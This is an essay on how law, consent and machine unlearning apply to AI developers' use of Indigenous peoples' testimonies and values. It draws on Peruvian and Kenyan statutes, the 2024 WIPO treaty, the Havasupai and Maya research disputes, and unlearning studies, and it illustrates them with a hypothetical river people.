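Some countries have passed special laws because copyright and patents fit traditional knowledge badly. Peru's Law 27811 (2002) protects Indigenous peoples' collective knowledge of the properties, uses and characteristics of biological diversity. The knowledge belongs to a people, not to individuals, and two or more peoples may hold it together. Anyone who wants to use it must get prior informed consent from a representative organisation, which must inform as many of the other holders as it can. Commercial use requires a written licence that gives the people an initial payment and at least 5% of gross sales before tax. At least another 10% goes into a fund for Indigenous development. The fund is also owed a share when the knowledge became public within the previous 20 years.

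These percentages suit a herbal remedy, where one piece of knowledge may account for most of the product. The river people's developer has revenue of 10 billion dollars, so it would have to pay 1.5 billion a year, three-quarters of its profit, for one contribution among thousands. The law would probably never require this, because a principle about restraint or gratitude could not count as knowledge of biological diversity, though a testimony about when the salmon spawn could.

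Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 is broader. It covers know-how, stories, riddles and other narratives, and protection lasts for as long as the material meets the Act's criteria. Third parties need prior consent to use the knowledge, as *Formal Recognition of Indigenous Data in AI* notes (the paper is from CIPIT, a centre for technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi). The testimonies would fit this Act well if the river ran through Kenya. But the Act is a national law, so a developer in California that copies a Kenyan archive's website is mostly beyond its reach.

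### The 2024 treaty on genetic resources

An international treaty could close that gap, and WIPO's members adopted one in May 2024 after 25 years of work. The WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge adds one duty to patent law. Applicants whose inventions are based on genetic resources must disclose the country of origin or the source. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge associated with those resources, they must disclose the people or local community that provided it, as IISD, a policy institute, explains. Applicants who don't know must declare that. A state may not cancel a patent merely because the applicant failed to disclose, unless there was fraud.

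The treaty comes into force three months after 15 states have joined, according to WIPO. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists four that had joined by August 2026: Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru. Liberia may become the fifth. allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026) reports that the country's Senate approved ratification in November, but a state joins only when it deposits the papers with WIPO.

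CIPIT argues that the treaty would help Indigenous peoples with AI. Its example is Nuru, an app that recognises crop disease from photographs of leaves and relies on the plant knowledge of small farmers in Kenya, many of them women. Disclosure would acknowledge these farmers as sources rather than "beneficiaries". But the duty to disclose applies only when someone files a patent application, and a company can train and sell a language model without filing one. Even if it did file, the application would cover a training method or a chip design, not an invention based on a plant's genes. Disclosure is also not consent, and CIPIT itself calls it a first step that must be followed by licences and compensation.

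AI could weaken the treaty even in the field it covers. WHO (2026) reported that at an event alongside the WIPO talks in September, law professor Margo Bagley said AI might speed up the discovery of drugs from traditional medicine while making the knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace. A chemist who gets a lead from a chatbot can truthfully declare that they do not know whose knowledge it came from.

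### The unfinished negotiations

A wider agreement, covering traditional knowledge in general and cultural expressions such as stories and songs, would be far more relevant to value shaping. WIPO's committee on the subject has instructions to finalise one in 2026 and 2027. Delegates failed to agree on its two draft texts when they met from 4 to 13 March 2026, and the committee carried the drafts over to its next session (WIPO, *IGC 52 Summary*), dated 16 to 25 September (WIPO, *Brief Summary of Documents*, 2026).

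Namboodiri (2026), in *Talks on protection of traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions stalled*, blames richer countries for the delay. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, but China's delegation also said there had been no substantive progress. Delegates could not agree to remove the brackets that mark the word "Peoples" as disputed, although the 2024 treaty uses it freely. Indigenous representatives want a rights-based instrument, which would give them enforceable rights. The Council of the European Union (2025) prefers a non-binding, "measures-based" one, which would let each state choose its means.

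Delegates also disagree about whether the instrument should apply retroactively, which may be the most important issue for AI. An instrument that covered only future taking would not apply to material that developers have already scraped. The peoples concerned can barely afford to attend, and WIPO's voluntary fund paid for only two representatives in March.

### Guardians in place of owners

An older dispute about whether ownership is the right idea at all lies behind the stalled drafts. Kristen Carpenter, Sonia Katyal and Angela Riley defended a version of ownership in "In Defense of Property" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2009). They argued that critics of cultural property picture an owner who can exclude everyone and sell at will, whereas under much Indigenous custom a people may have duties to look after a place, an object or a song for its ancestors and descendants. Property law can recognise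 these duties as stewardship even when someone else holds the title. They based their case on peoplehood, the idea that some things are so bound up with a group's identity that it could not continue as the same people without a say over them.

New Zealand has the most detailed plan for doing something like this. In 1991 six Māori claimants brought the claim known as Wai 262 to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown. The Tribunal's report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* (2011), based protection on the relationship between a work and its *kaitiaki*, or guardians, rather than on full ownership. Under its proposals, anyone who wanted to make commercial use of a work that embodies ancestral knowledge and has identifiable guardians would have to consult those guardians and, where appropriate, get their consent. The same would apply to knowledge that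 has its own guardians. Works that only draw on Māori style generally would be free for commercial use. Anyone could object to offensive or derogatory public use of any of this material. The recommendations do not bind the government.

The river people's testimonies pass both tests easily. An elder's account of her family's fishing place clearly has a guardian, and a steward's powers would let the council object if a developer used parts of the account as advertising copy or trained a comic character on it. The principles have a weaker claim, because one like "Let the first fish pass" may have guardians on four rivers, none with a better claim than the others. The Tribunal's scheme would probably protect it from insult and little else. Carpenter, Katyal and Riley would have to show that the river people could not remain itself if outsiders held the same principle. That is hard to believe,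 because the people would be glad to see the principle spread.

Anupam Chander and Madhavi Sunder criticized openness on different grounds in "The Romance of the Public Domain" (2004). The public domain is the material that anyone may use because no one has exclusive rights in it. Chander and Sunder argued that its defenders assume a resource open to everyone will benefit everyone, when people with money, skill and equipment take most of the gain. Their examples included the plants and medical knowledge of poorer countries, which foreign companies could collect for free and turn into patented products.

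AI training fits this argument closely. The river people and the developer are equally free to train a large model on old folklore collections, but only the developer has the computers to do it. The argument applies equally to principles and testimonies, so it applies more widely than stewardship does. But it supports less control. If the wrong lies in unequal gains, a levy or free use of the finished model could correct it without anyone needing the power to forbid training. The argument therefore doesn't support the objection of an elder who thinks that certain stories should never enter a machine.

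### The case against owning culture

In *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), the anthropologist Michael Brown sympathised with many of the grievances but thought that ownership was the wrong remedy. Cultures borrow from each other and have no clear boundaries, so a law that assigns each element to one group would have to invent boundaries and appoint officials to enforce them. People also cannot repossess a story as they could a piece of land. Brown worried that ownership would harm the public domain and free expression, and he preferred negotiated agreements between peoples and the museums, archives and park authorities they deal with.

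His objections have limited force against claims to testimonies. We can establish that a particular woman spoke on a particular day, and on what understanding, without defining the boundaries of her culture. An agreement with the archive that keeps the tape is the kind of solution he favoured. His objections are much stronger against claims to principles. If the law allowed people to own moral principles, anyone could claim one, and companies, churches and governments have better lawyers than a river council does. A trawler firm might claim a principle about maximising the catch. A government could forbid developers to train models on its official doctrines, even to teach the models to criticise them.

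The open-knowledge movement, which includes Wikipedia's volunteers and the designers of open licences, also worries that if readers needed permission to learn, quote or correct, those with the least money and the fewest contacts would be the first to go without. These include members of the community itself, such as a young woman in the city who disagrees with the elders and may depend on a public archive to read her own people's stories. But open sharing has seemed less clearly harmless since developers began to train AI on openly shared work. Kochetkov, who supports open science, finds that Creative Commons licences, the standard tool for sharing work freely, do not deal adequately with AI training, and he wants authors to be able to refuse it.

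Part of the movement has begun to qualify its own rule. In August 2026, *Wikimedia and GLAMs* (Janke, 2026) described a guide to Indigenous cultural and intellectual property that Janke's law firm had written with Wikimedia Australia. The guide starts from the principle that sharing material can be legal but culturally wrong. Janke gives the example of an editor who describes a museum object using a 1940s ethnography. Wikipedia's rules count the book as a reliable source because it was published, even though the collector may have misspelled the object's name and misunderstood its purpose. The rules don't give the same standing to elders who know better. The guide recommends putting accuracy and good relationships ahead of quantity, and respecting Indigenous authority over what editors share.

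Wikimedia Australia has adopted the guide for its board, its staff and the projects it funds, while for ordinary editors it is advice. Janke helped write the guide and it is only months old, so her account is better evidence of its aims than of its results. But the guide gives advocates of ownership some of what they want without creating any property. It could keep a restricted recording of testimony off a site that developers are likely to copy. It also offers accurate statements of principles, such as the first-fish rule with the river and season it applies to, instead of a collector's guess.

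### Why a testimony is easier to claim than a principle

One reason is that it is harder to prove where a model got a value than where it got a passage of text. If a model recites a passage from an elder's testimony, the council can compare the two texts. But if it advises someone to spare the first fish, it may have learned that from any of four peoples or from a biology textbook, or inferred it from facts about spawning.

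Control over a rule would also restrict other people more than control over a recording of it. When an elder controls a recording, she can stop others from using it, but they can still fish as she does, argue with her or teach their children the same rule. Control over the rule itself would limit what others may say and how they may live.

The law best protects the elder's words, which are also what a developer can most easily do without. Anthropic's researchers improved a model's conduct with stories that an AI had written to order. A developer that wants a model to show restraint could commission a thousand such stories about rivers, and so teach the river people's value without using the elder's testimony. Neither copyright nor most versions of stewardship would prevent this.

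The council is therefore in its strongest position before it shows the principles to anyone. It can require a developer that wants the full principles, with the reasoning behind them, to sign a contract first. The contract may cover uses that property law doesn't restrict, such as restating a principle or using it in a later model. But it binds only the company that signs, and it requires someone with the authority to sign for the whole people.

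## Who can consent on behalf of a community?

Before a developer signs an agreement with a council of elders, it has to find out whether the council has the authority to sign for the community. The standard for such agreements is free, prior and informed consent, which Indigenous peoples and their lawyers developed mostly in disputes over mines, dams and logging. The most detailed official account is *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a small group of specialists who advise the Human Rights Council.

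### What each word asks of a developer

"Free" excludes coercion and manipulation. The Expert Mechanism adds that a consultation must not restrict people's access to existing services, and that they should not feel compelled to take part or to continue. Suppose the developer already gives the river people speech-recognition software for their language. If it hinted that keeping the software depended on providing the testimonies, their consent would not be free. Pressure can also arise without anyone applying it. If the council believes that developers have already copied older versions of its stories, it may agree only because refusing seems pointless.

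"Prior" means before any decision that lets the project go ahead. Consultation should start while the project is still an idea, and the people need time to decide in their own way. For value shaping, consultation with the council should start before anyone writes the questions for the judges, chooses the languages or sets the date of the training run. A council that meets only outside the fishing season may need half a year to decide. If the material has already been scraped, prior consent is no longer possible, and the council can only accept or reject a settlement.

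The requirement that consent be "informed" is the hardest to meet. The Expert Mechanism says people should be told, in a language they understand, the nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of a project, the reasons for it, any compensation and all the potential harms. A mining company can describe the pit and road it plans to build, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable plan to describe, because people use the model for tasks the developer never thought of. The developer may also train later models on its answers, and if it publishes the model's weights, anyone can retrain the model for their own purposes. On a strict reading, nobody could give informed consent to contributing knowledge to such a model.

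Medical researchers met the same difficulty with stored blood and tissue. Many now ask for "broad consent", in which a donor agrees to a range of future studies that a committee will review one at a time. The donor knows the limits and who will decide, though not what the studies will be. An AI developer could similarly say which training steps will use the testimonies, who will keep the recordings, whether it will publish the model, what uses its policies forbid and how far it could undo the contribution later. It can also admit that it cannot foresee everything. A more cautious version would cover a single model and require a new agreement for its successor. That would take more meetings, but each time the council would be deciding about something the developer can describe.

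*EMRIP19* (2026), a July statement by the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, objects to treating a click on a box as consent, since many people in Indigenous communities across Asia may not have read or understood the terms. Many of those communities also lack reliable internet.

The Expert Mechanism describes consent as a negotiation that continues through a project's planning, execution and follow-up, and in which the people may make a counterproposal. For example, the council might offer its principles only for questions about rivers. Whether consent amounts to a veto has long been disputed. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Report on the study on implementing free, prior and informed consent* (2023) mentions a continuing debate over whether to call consent a right, a principle or a safeguard. Governments resist a veto mainly because one people could block a dam or a mine that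 the rest of the country wants. That worry carries little weight here, because the developer would still have 995,000 other judgements if the river people refused.

### A member's consent and her people's

Free, prior and informed consent belongs to a people as a whole. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is firm that individual members can neither hold nor exercise it, because its purpose is to safeguard collective rights. But an elder who records an interview also has her own rights over her voice, time and private life. The American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples covers both. It tells states to prevent research on "Indigenous Peoples and individuals" without free, prior and informed consent, as the Expert Mechanism's *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025) explains.

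The two kinds of consent protect different things, so neither can replace the other. The elder's testimony stays out unless she agrees, even if the council does. Without the council's agreement, she can still share her own memories and opinions, but not a teaching that the council withholds. A recording often mixes personal memories with such teachings, so someone who knows the people's rules will have to separate them.

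A liberal critic will object that this gives officials a veto over what a member may say. The rule binds the developer, so the elder remains free to speak, publish and quarrel with the council. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't help a member who wants to tell a developer that the council is corrupt, or that the fishing rules favour a few families. These are her opinions about her people and not its teachings, so the council's refusal should have no effect.

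### Blood given for diabetes research

The Havasupai, a tribe of several hundred people who live in the Grand Canyon, learned what can go wrong when community and individual consent differ in scope. In 1989 a member worried about diabetes approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, who brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. Between 1990 and 1994 the researchers collected more than 200 blood samples. The tribal council had supported a diabetes project, and members understood it as one, but the form that donors signed was much broader and allowed the study of "behavioral/medical disorders".

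Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research was especially painful because a theory that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia contradicts its own account of its origin in the canyon. The Havasupai found out by chance in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's doctoral presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the samples. The tribe barred the university's researchers from its land, and lawsuits followed. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal court revived it in 2008.

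In April 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, about $17,000 each, to return the remaining blood and to give the tribe other help. Amy Harmon reported the settlement in "Indian Tribe Wins Fight to Limit Research of Its DNA" (*The New York Times*, 2010). Markow maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies, and the wording of the form gave her claim some support. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the form was enough, and the case set no precedent.

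AI developers face much the same problem, because preference judgements and recordings last as long as someone keeps the files, and a later team will think of new uses for them. A form that permits training "to improve our models" is about as informative as one that permits the study of behavioural and medical disorders. The case also suggests that when the individual consent form permits more than the council approved, the council's narrower permission should govern anything the people hold in common. Otherwise, a developer could obtain the council's approval for one purpose and then collect signatures for another.

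### Who could speak for the Maya?

Unlike the Havasupai, who had a tribal council that everyone recognised, the Maya of the Chiapas highlands in southern Mexico, who number in the hundreds of thousands, had no body that could speak for all of them. In 1998 a US government programme awarded $2.5 million over five years to a project that would search their medicinal plants for new drugs. Brent Berlin and Elois Ann Berlin, University of Georgia anthropologists who had studied Maya plant medicine for many years, led the project with the Mexican research college ECOSUR and a small Welsh company.

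The Berlins went from village to village, explaining the project in local languages, partly through short plays. They asked each community to decide in its assembly, as it would on other matters. Dozens of communities agreed. The team also planned a non-profit organisation that would receive a share of any profits for all the highland Maya.

In 1999 COMPITCH, a federation of Indigenous healers' and midwives' organisations, began a public campaign against the project, with support from RAFI, a Canadian advocacy group. COMPITCH argued that the knowledge belonged to all the Maya of the region, so no village could license it alone, and that the researchers should not have created the organisation that was to represent the Maya. It wanted the work to stop until Mexico had proper laws and the Maya had their own institutions to deal with such offers. The Berlins replied that the federation spoke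 for only some healers, that most of the plant knowledge was common in ordinary households, and that RAFI had no mandate from anyone in Chiapas. ECOSUR withdrew in 2001, and the American funders ended the project that November.

The villages and the federation were each right that the other could not speak for the region, but a loud objection was enough to stop a public college from continuing with the project. One may see this as protecting people nobody had asked, or as letting a minority overrule villages that had agreed. Joshua Rosenthal, who managed the US programme, compared the project in *Current Anthropology* in 2006 with one in Peru, where federations of the Aguaruna people had negotiated an agreement. He attributed much of the difference to whether a people already had institutions that could negotiate at the right level.

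The Expert Mechanism says that representative institutions should have adequate resources without losing their independence. In practice, a developer funding such a body would have to provide the money early, have no say over who sits on it, and not make the funding conditional on consent.

### The gatekeeper objection

In 1998, geneticists were planning to sample DNA from populations around the world, and some proposed asking each population, as well as each donor, for consent. That year, the bioethicist Eric Juengst argued in "Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research", published in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, that even where an institution exists to give consent, it rarely matches the group that the research affects.

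Juengst argued that a village council may have real authority, but a genetic finding about the village also applies to relatives in the next valley and emigrants abroad, who had no part in the decision. A group large enough to include everyone affected, such as a whole ethnic group, usually has no one who can speak for it. Local refusal also achieves little, because the researcher can sample the next valley and publish a result that applies to both. Juengst also thought it morally dangerous to ask a tribe to authorise research on "its" genes, because doing so suggests that a social group is a biological unit, a mistake racists have long made. He preferred to warn individual donors about the risks to their group and to fight discrimination directly.

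Much of this also applies to values such as the first-fish rule, which three other peoples could still supply. There is a similar moral danger too. A developer who asks for "the river people's values" assumes that 8,000 people share the same values, and a model trained on the answer may reproduce that assumption for everyone who asks about them.

However, his argument depends on a fact about DNA that does not hold for all knowledge. Relatives share genes, so no one can keep a shared variant private. But only certain people know a restricted testimony, so their refusal keeps it out of the training data. His objection is therefore strong against consent to widely held principles but weak against consent to restricted testimonies.

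Defenders of group consent have mostly accepted that the match is imperfect and tried to improve it. A people can write a community protocol, which sets out in advance who decides, about what, and how an outsider should apply. The best-known example is the San Code of Research Ethics, which three San communities in South Africa, the !Xun, Khwe and ǂKhomani, launched in March 2017. The San are the peoples descended from southern Africa's early hunter-gatherers. In 2010 *Nature* had published the genomes of San men from Namibia. The men had agreed individually, but San leaders complained that nobody had consulted their organisations and that the paper contained private details.

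The code rests on respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and proper process. Researchers must apply to the South African San Council, so they avoid the guesswork about whom to ask that ended the project in Chiapas. The Council had earlier negotiated a share of the profits from the Hoodia plant. Researchers must also write in plain language, discuss possible benefits with the community before they start, and return with the results as promised. In serious cases the San may put offenders in a "black book". But the code is not a statute. It relies on researchers needing access to the community, and a developer who finds San stories on the web does not need it. Most San also live outside the three communities that issued the code, in Botswana and Namibia.

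Nested councils are another way to narrow the gap that Juengst identified. Local bodies decide about local knowledge and send delegates to a wider body that decides about shared knowledge. Inuit in Canada have roughly this structure, in which the leaders of four regional organisations govern a national one. The Expert Mechanism reports that Inuit used their own governance to decide on a National Inuit Health Survey, and that Inuit organisations run every phase of it. Few peoples have such a structure, and those that do usually built it over decades for land claims.

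The most modest reply is to limit each consent to what the consenting body holds. A council would consent to the use of its own recordings and its own wording of a principle, under a contract stating that it speaks for nobody else. Juengst could fairly object that this leaves the wider group as exposed as before, but it does prevent a developer from claiming the agreement of people who never gave it.

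### People the council may not speak for

The most common case is knowledge that several peoples share. If all of them had to agree, any one could block the rest, but accepting consent from any one would reward whichever people was poorest or quickest to agree. Peru's law on collective knowledge accepts one people's consent but requires that the other holders be informed. This seems right for teachings that people tell openly. For a restricted teaching, every known holder should have to agree, because once one holder discloses it, the others cannot make it secret again.

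Members who have moved to the city may have no vote on the council, yet a developer will find them first because they are online and speak the national language. A group of judges recruited through the internet could consist almost entirely of people who have not fished for years and whom the council does not represent. They can give their own opinions, but membership alone does not give them authority over the community's knowledge. At a July 2026 panel, according to a United Nations transcript, the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista urged projects to check people's credentials and authority, so that identity does not take the place of knowledge.

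A council may also leave out people in its own community. According to the Expert Mechanism, women tend to pass knowledge from one generation to the next. The Philippine human rights commission told it that Indigenous women there often have less schooling and literacy, which keeps them out of data collection. A council of older men might therefore give away women's knowledge after a meeting that few women could follow. In Cugley's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge*, the legal scholar Claire Charters, who is Māori, describes a recurring question at the UN about how far Indigenous people discriminate against their own women and how far colonisation drives this.

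An outsider has no good way to make a council more representative. Under the 2018 study, peoples choose their own representatives, "with attention to gender" and to other groups within the community, so a company that insisted on a quota of women or young people would be interfering in the self-government it is supposed to respect. It can instead ask the women who hold a body of knowledge for their own agreement, at a separate meeting, in addition to the council's. It can ask the council to record who disagreed. It can also decline the contribution, since nobody has a right to have a developer accept what they offer.

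Some communities have no recognised authority. Healers in Bushbuckridge, South Africa, created one in 2009, when healers from different language groups formed an association, agreed to pool their knowledge and wrote a protocol that let a committee negotiate for them. This worked because they were few enough to meet. A scattered people, or a group of fishing villages that each govern themselves, may be unable to give collective consent for a long time. Developers are not entitled to take their knowledge without that consent, but a developer who leaves it out will train on other people's values.

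Religious traditions vary even more. The Catholic Church has an office that can state its doctrine, though not what a billion Catholics believe. Sunni Islam, Hinduism and most of Judaism have no such office, and a scholar whom many follow in one city may have no standing in the next. Churches and mosques also do not hold the right to free, prior and informed consent under the UN Declaration. Scripture is usually public, and believers generally want others to read it. A developer working with these traditions should claim less than the community's consent. It can ask individual scholars and ordinary believers, report their answers as individual views, and publish what it plans to use so that others in the tradition can object. Rites reserved for initiates are an exception and need the same care as a restricted testimony.

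### What UN bodies have asked for

UN meetings have taken up consent and AI with growing urgency since 2025. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, an advisory body, asked UN entities in its *Draft report* (2025) for the "meaningful inclusion" of Indigenous peoples in their work on AI, but its recommendation did not mention consent. The Expert Mechanism's study on data, from the same month, went further and advised states and companies to ensure free, prior and informed consent in AI. It also told everyone who holds Indigenous data to give effect to "individual and collective consent", including when generative AI uses the data.

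By 2026 the usual demand was for consent at every stage. In April Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a former chair of the Permanent Forum, told Mongabay that AI becomes harmful when it is imposed without such consent (*AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts*, 2026). At the July panel, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said the rights of Indigenous peoples, including consent, must apply throughout the life of AI systems, and Australia's speaker took a similar position. In September Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park called in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle* for consent throughout design, deployment, evaluation and revision.

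None of these calls explains how a developer would do this. If a developer released three models a year and sought consent at those four stages, the river council would face twelve decisions a year from one company. The Expert Mechanism reports "research fatigue" among Inuit in Greenland, who are tired of constant studies that bring them no noticeable improvement. The calls also leave open whether a refusal at the deployment stage would stop the model or only remove the people's material, who would pay for the meetings, and what a developer should do when two bodies of the same people disagree. The phrase "individual and collective consent" comes with no rule for when an individual and the collective give different answers.

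Some of this silence is deliberate, because a UN document cannot name the council that must sign if peoples have the right to choose their own representatives. Collective consent to large-scale data-gathering is also possible. Colombia held a consent process for its 2018 census, although the Expert Mechanism records mistrust there about how others use the data. But several participants in the debate want more than principles. The NSW Aboriginal Land Council's *EMRIP Intervention Agenda Item 8* (2026) says that the Declaration's rights clearly apply to AI and that the challenge is implementing them. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus asked the Expert Mechanism for specific guidance on AI, and wants decisions to follow customary law and collective processes. Arista observed that people who speak of data sovereignty hardly agree on what it means, much less on the mechanisms, and asked whether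 anyone has a right to refuse.

### Two councils on one river

Suppose the river people turn out to have a council on each side of the border. The council on the near side, which has been talking to the developer, agrees to the project, and the council on the far side refuses. Of the 40 testimonies, 31 come from elders on the near side and 9 from the far side. Of the 60 judges, 48 live on the near side and 12 on the far side.

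Each testimony needs the agreement of both the speaker and the council responsible for the teachings in it. The far council's refusal therefore keeps out the 9 testimonies from across the border, even if the elders who gave them are willing, except for passages that are purely their own memories. If 6 of the other 31 retell a story that both sides hold and tell only at certain ceremonies, both councils must agree, so the refusal keeps those 6 out too, leaving 25. Openly told stories can stay, provided the near council informs the far one.

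The 5,000 judgements belong to the people who made them. A judge who prefers one chatbot answer to another is giving her own opinion, so her agreement is enough, and the 12 judges across the border may take part if they wish. But they cannot let the developer describe the result as the judgement of their people. If each judge made about the same number, roughly 1,000 of the 5,000 would have to be included without that label. The accompanying written comments need to be checked in case a judge quoted a restricted teaching to explain her choice.

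No individual can give the 12 principles, because they state what the people as a whole hold. The developer would need consent from both councils to present them as the principles of the whole river people. If the other council refuses, the developer can still accept them from the near council, under that council's name, if both sides teach them openly. The other three peoples who let the first fish pass need not agree, because the council is licensing only its own wording and reasons.

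By refusing, the council across the border can keep out the restricted material and its people's name, but it can't stop the principles from affecting its members. A fisher there who asks the model about the salmon run may get advice shaped by principles that her council declined to contribute. The developer should tell the council this before it decides.

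## Can consent be withdrawn after a model has been trained?

The council across the border refused before training began, when a refusal is easy to respect. The near council agreed, but suppose it changes its mind two years later, perhaps because the developer has started selling a fishing app that the elders dislike. If consent is a continuing negotiation, as the UN's Expert Mechanism holds, the council should be able to withdraw it. When the Havasupai objected to the use of their blood, the university could at least return the remaining samples. The developer has nothing comparable to return, because each testimony has slightly changed a great many of the billions of numbers that make up its model.

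The council could be asking for any of four things:

- that the developer delete the recordings, transcripts and judgements from its storage;
- that it leave them out when it trains its next model;
- that it remove their effect from the model people are using now;
- that it recall every copy of that model, and every other model trained from it.

Deleting files and leaving them out of the next model mostly depend on record-keeping, and a developer with poor records of where its data came from may fail to do either. Making an already trained model behave as if certain data had never been used, which is called unlearning, is a hard technical problem. Copies that have already been distributed are often impossible to recall.

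### Training again without the data

The surest way to remove data's effect on a model is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Developers can't simply subtract the effect, because each adjustment in training builds on all the earlier ones. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a method as unlearning a piece of data if it could produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without that data. Methods that meet this standard are called exact.

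Their own method reduces the retraining needed after a withdrawal by preparing for it in advance. The developer divides the data into parts called shards, trains a separate small model on each without sharing information between them, and combines their answers by vote. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the models whose shards held that person's data. To save more time, the developer can train each model on its shard in slices and keep a copy of the model before adding each slice. Retraining then starts from the last copy made before the withdrawn data was added.

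With 20 shards, removing data kept in one shard costs a twentieth of a full retraining. If the data is spread over all 20, removal costs as much as starting again. For k items scattered at random over S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k).

The river people's 40 testimonies would be spread across about 17 of the 20 shards, and their 5,000 judgements would be spread across all 20. Even one judge's 83 or so judgements would probably include some in every shard. A developer that thinks the people might withdraw should therefore keep their material together from the start.

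Bourtoule and colleagues tested splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing data was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of labelled photographs, removal was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each small model was trained on too little data. Starting each small model from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about two points.

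These systems sorted things into categories, and it would be harder to combine essays from 20 chatbots by vote. The method would better suit the scoring model that developers build from preference data, because it outputs a number and the developer could average the scores from 20 such models. But a language model trained on the old scores would still be affected by them until the developer retrained it too.

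A newer exact method replays the original training run with the withdrawn items blanked out. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) removed a random 5% of the examples from a training run on a model with about 2.8 billion parameters. Every parameter matched that of a separate reference run in which those examples had no effect. The developer must have recorded the order of the data, the random seeds and other settings during the first run, so the method cannot help with models that already exist. The replay also has to start before the first withdrawn item appeared. If 40 withdrawn testimonies were scattered at random through the data, the first would appear on average 1/41 of the way through the run, so the developer would have to repeat almost 98% of it. The replay would be short if the developer had trained on the testimonies last.

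### Suppressing what a model has learned

Because retraining is so expensive, most researchers who study how to remove data from language models try to approximate it. A common technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Researchers usually add a second goal that protects the model's other abilities. They then test whether the model does badly on the removed material and still does well on everything else, and whether an attacker could tell that the material was once in the training data.

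A model can pass these tests and still retain most of what it was supposed to lose. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried several techniques for removing a set of scientific abstracts and computer code from a model with six billion parameters. The model's accuracy on that text was 78.9% beforehand. One form of gradient ascent lowered it to between 66% and 71%, depending on the strength used, but one short round of further training raised it back to about 77%.

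That further training used the removed text itself, so a developer could object that the researchers had just taught it to the model again. But training on harmless text can also bring back removed knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed the names of ten invented authors from a model, then trained it on questions about different authors, phrased like the questions used in the removal. The names came back, and more readily than after training on other facts about the same ten people. The removal had mainly suppressed the sentence pattern and left much of the knowledge in place. When the researchers first reworded the material to be removed in many different ways and ran the removal for long enough, the names did not return.

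Researchers disagree about whether later training on unrelated text can restore removed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few related examples fully restored knowledge of biology and hacking that could help an attacker, but unrelated examples did not. The two studies used different removal techniques and material, which may explain the disagreement. Either result should worry a community, because developers routinely keep training their models, and the later data may well include other people's stories about salmon.

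Resistance to relearning can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some treated models regained little of the removed material after modest further training, but only because the treatment had badly damaged their general abilities. Two other models, each with eight billion parameters, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the material. Newer techniques resist relearning better. The technique in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reduced recovery for every older method it was combined with, although training on more of the original data still restored more of the material. The technique in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than its rivals but not as well as full retraining.

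Information removed from a model in one language may also remain accessible in another language or script. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed invented facts from a model in English and then asked about them in other languages. The model passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. The experiment covered only widely spoken languages. If the pattern holds for smaller ones, a developer could remove the English translation of an elder's testimony, test the result in English and report success. The elder's grandchildren could still get the story by asking in their own language.

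A contract that promises "unlearning" may therefore commit the developer to very little. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word only for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data, judged against a model retrained without that data. They would call other techniques suppression, editing or refusal. The river council should insist on the same distinction. If the developer only stops a model from reciting a ceremonial story, that may satisfy an elder who doesn't want strangers to hear it, but not one who thinks the story should never have been put into a machine.

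### When the contribution is a value

A developer can quickly delete a principle from its value specification, but by then the model has also learned from the training texts and rankings that the developer produced from that principle. If each of the river people's 12 principles led to 1,000 texts, the developer would also have to find 12,000 texts, which it could do only if it had recorded which principle each came from.

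It is also hard to tell whether a model has lost a value. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that test the removal of books, news, facts about people and knowledge of a subject. A tester can ask for a forgotten name and see whether the model gives it. But a model can learn to spare the first fish from other sources, so its advice about salmon doesn't prove whether the developer kept its promise. The numbers inside the model can't prove this either, which is why Abdullah X bases his claim on records of the training procedure. An auditor for the council would have to inspect those records too.

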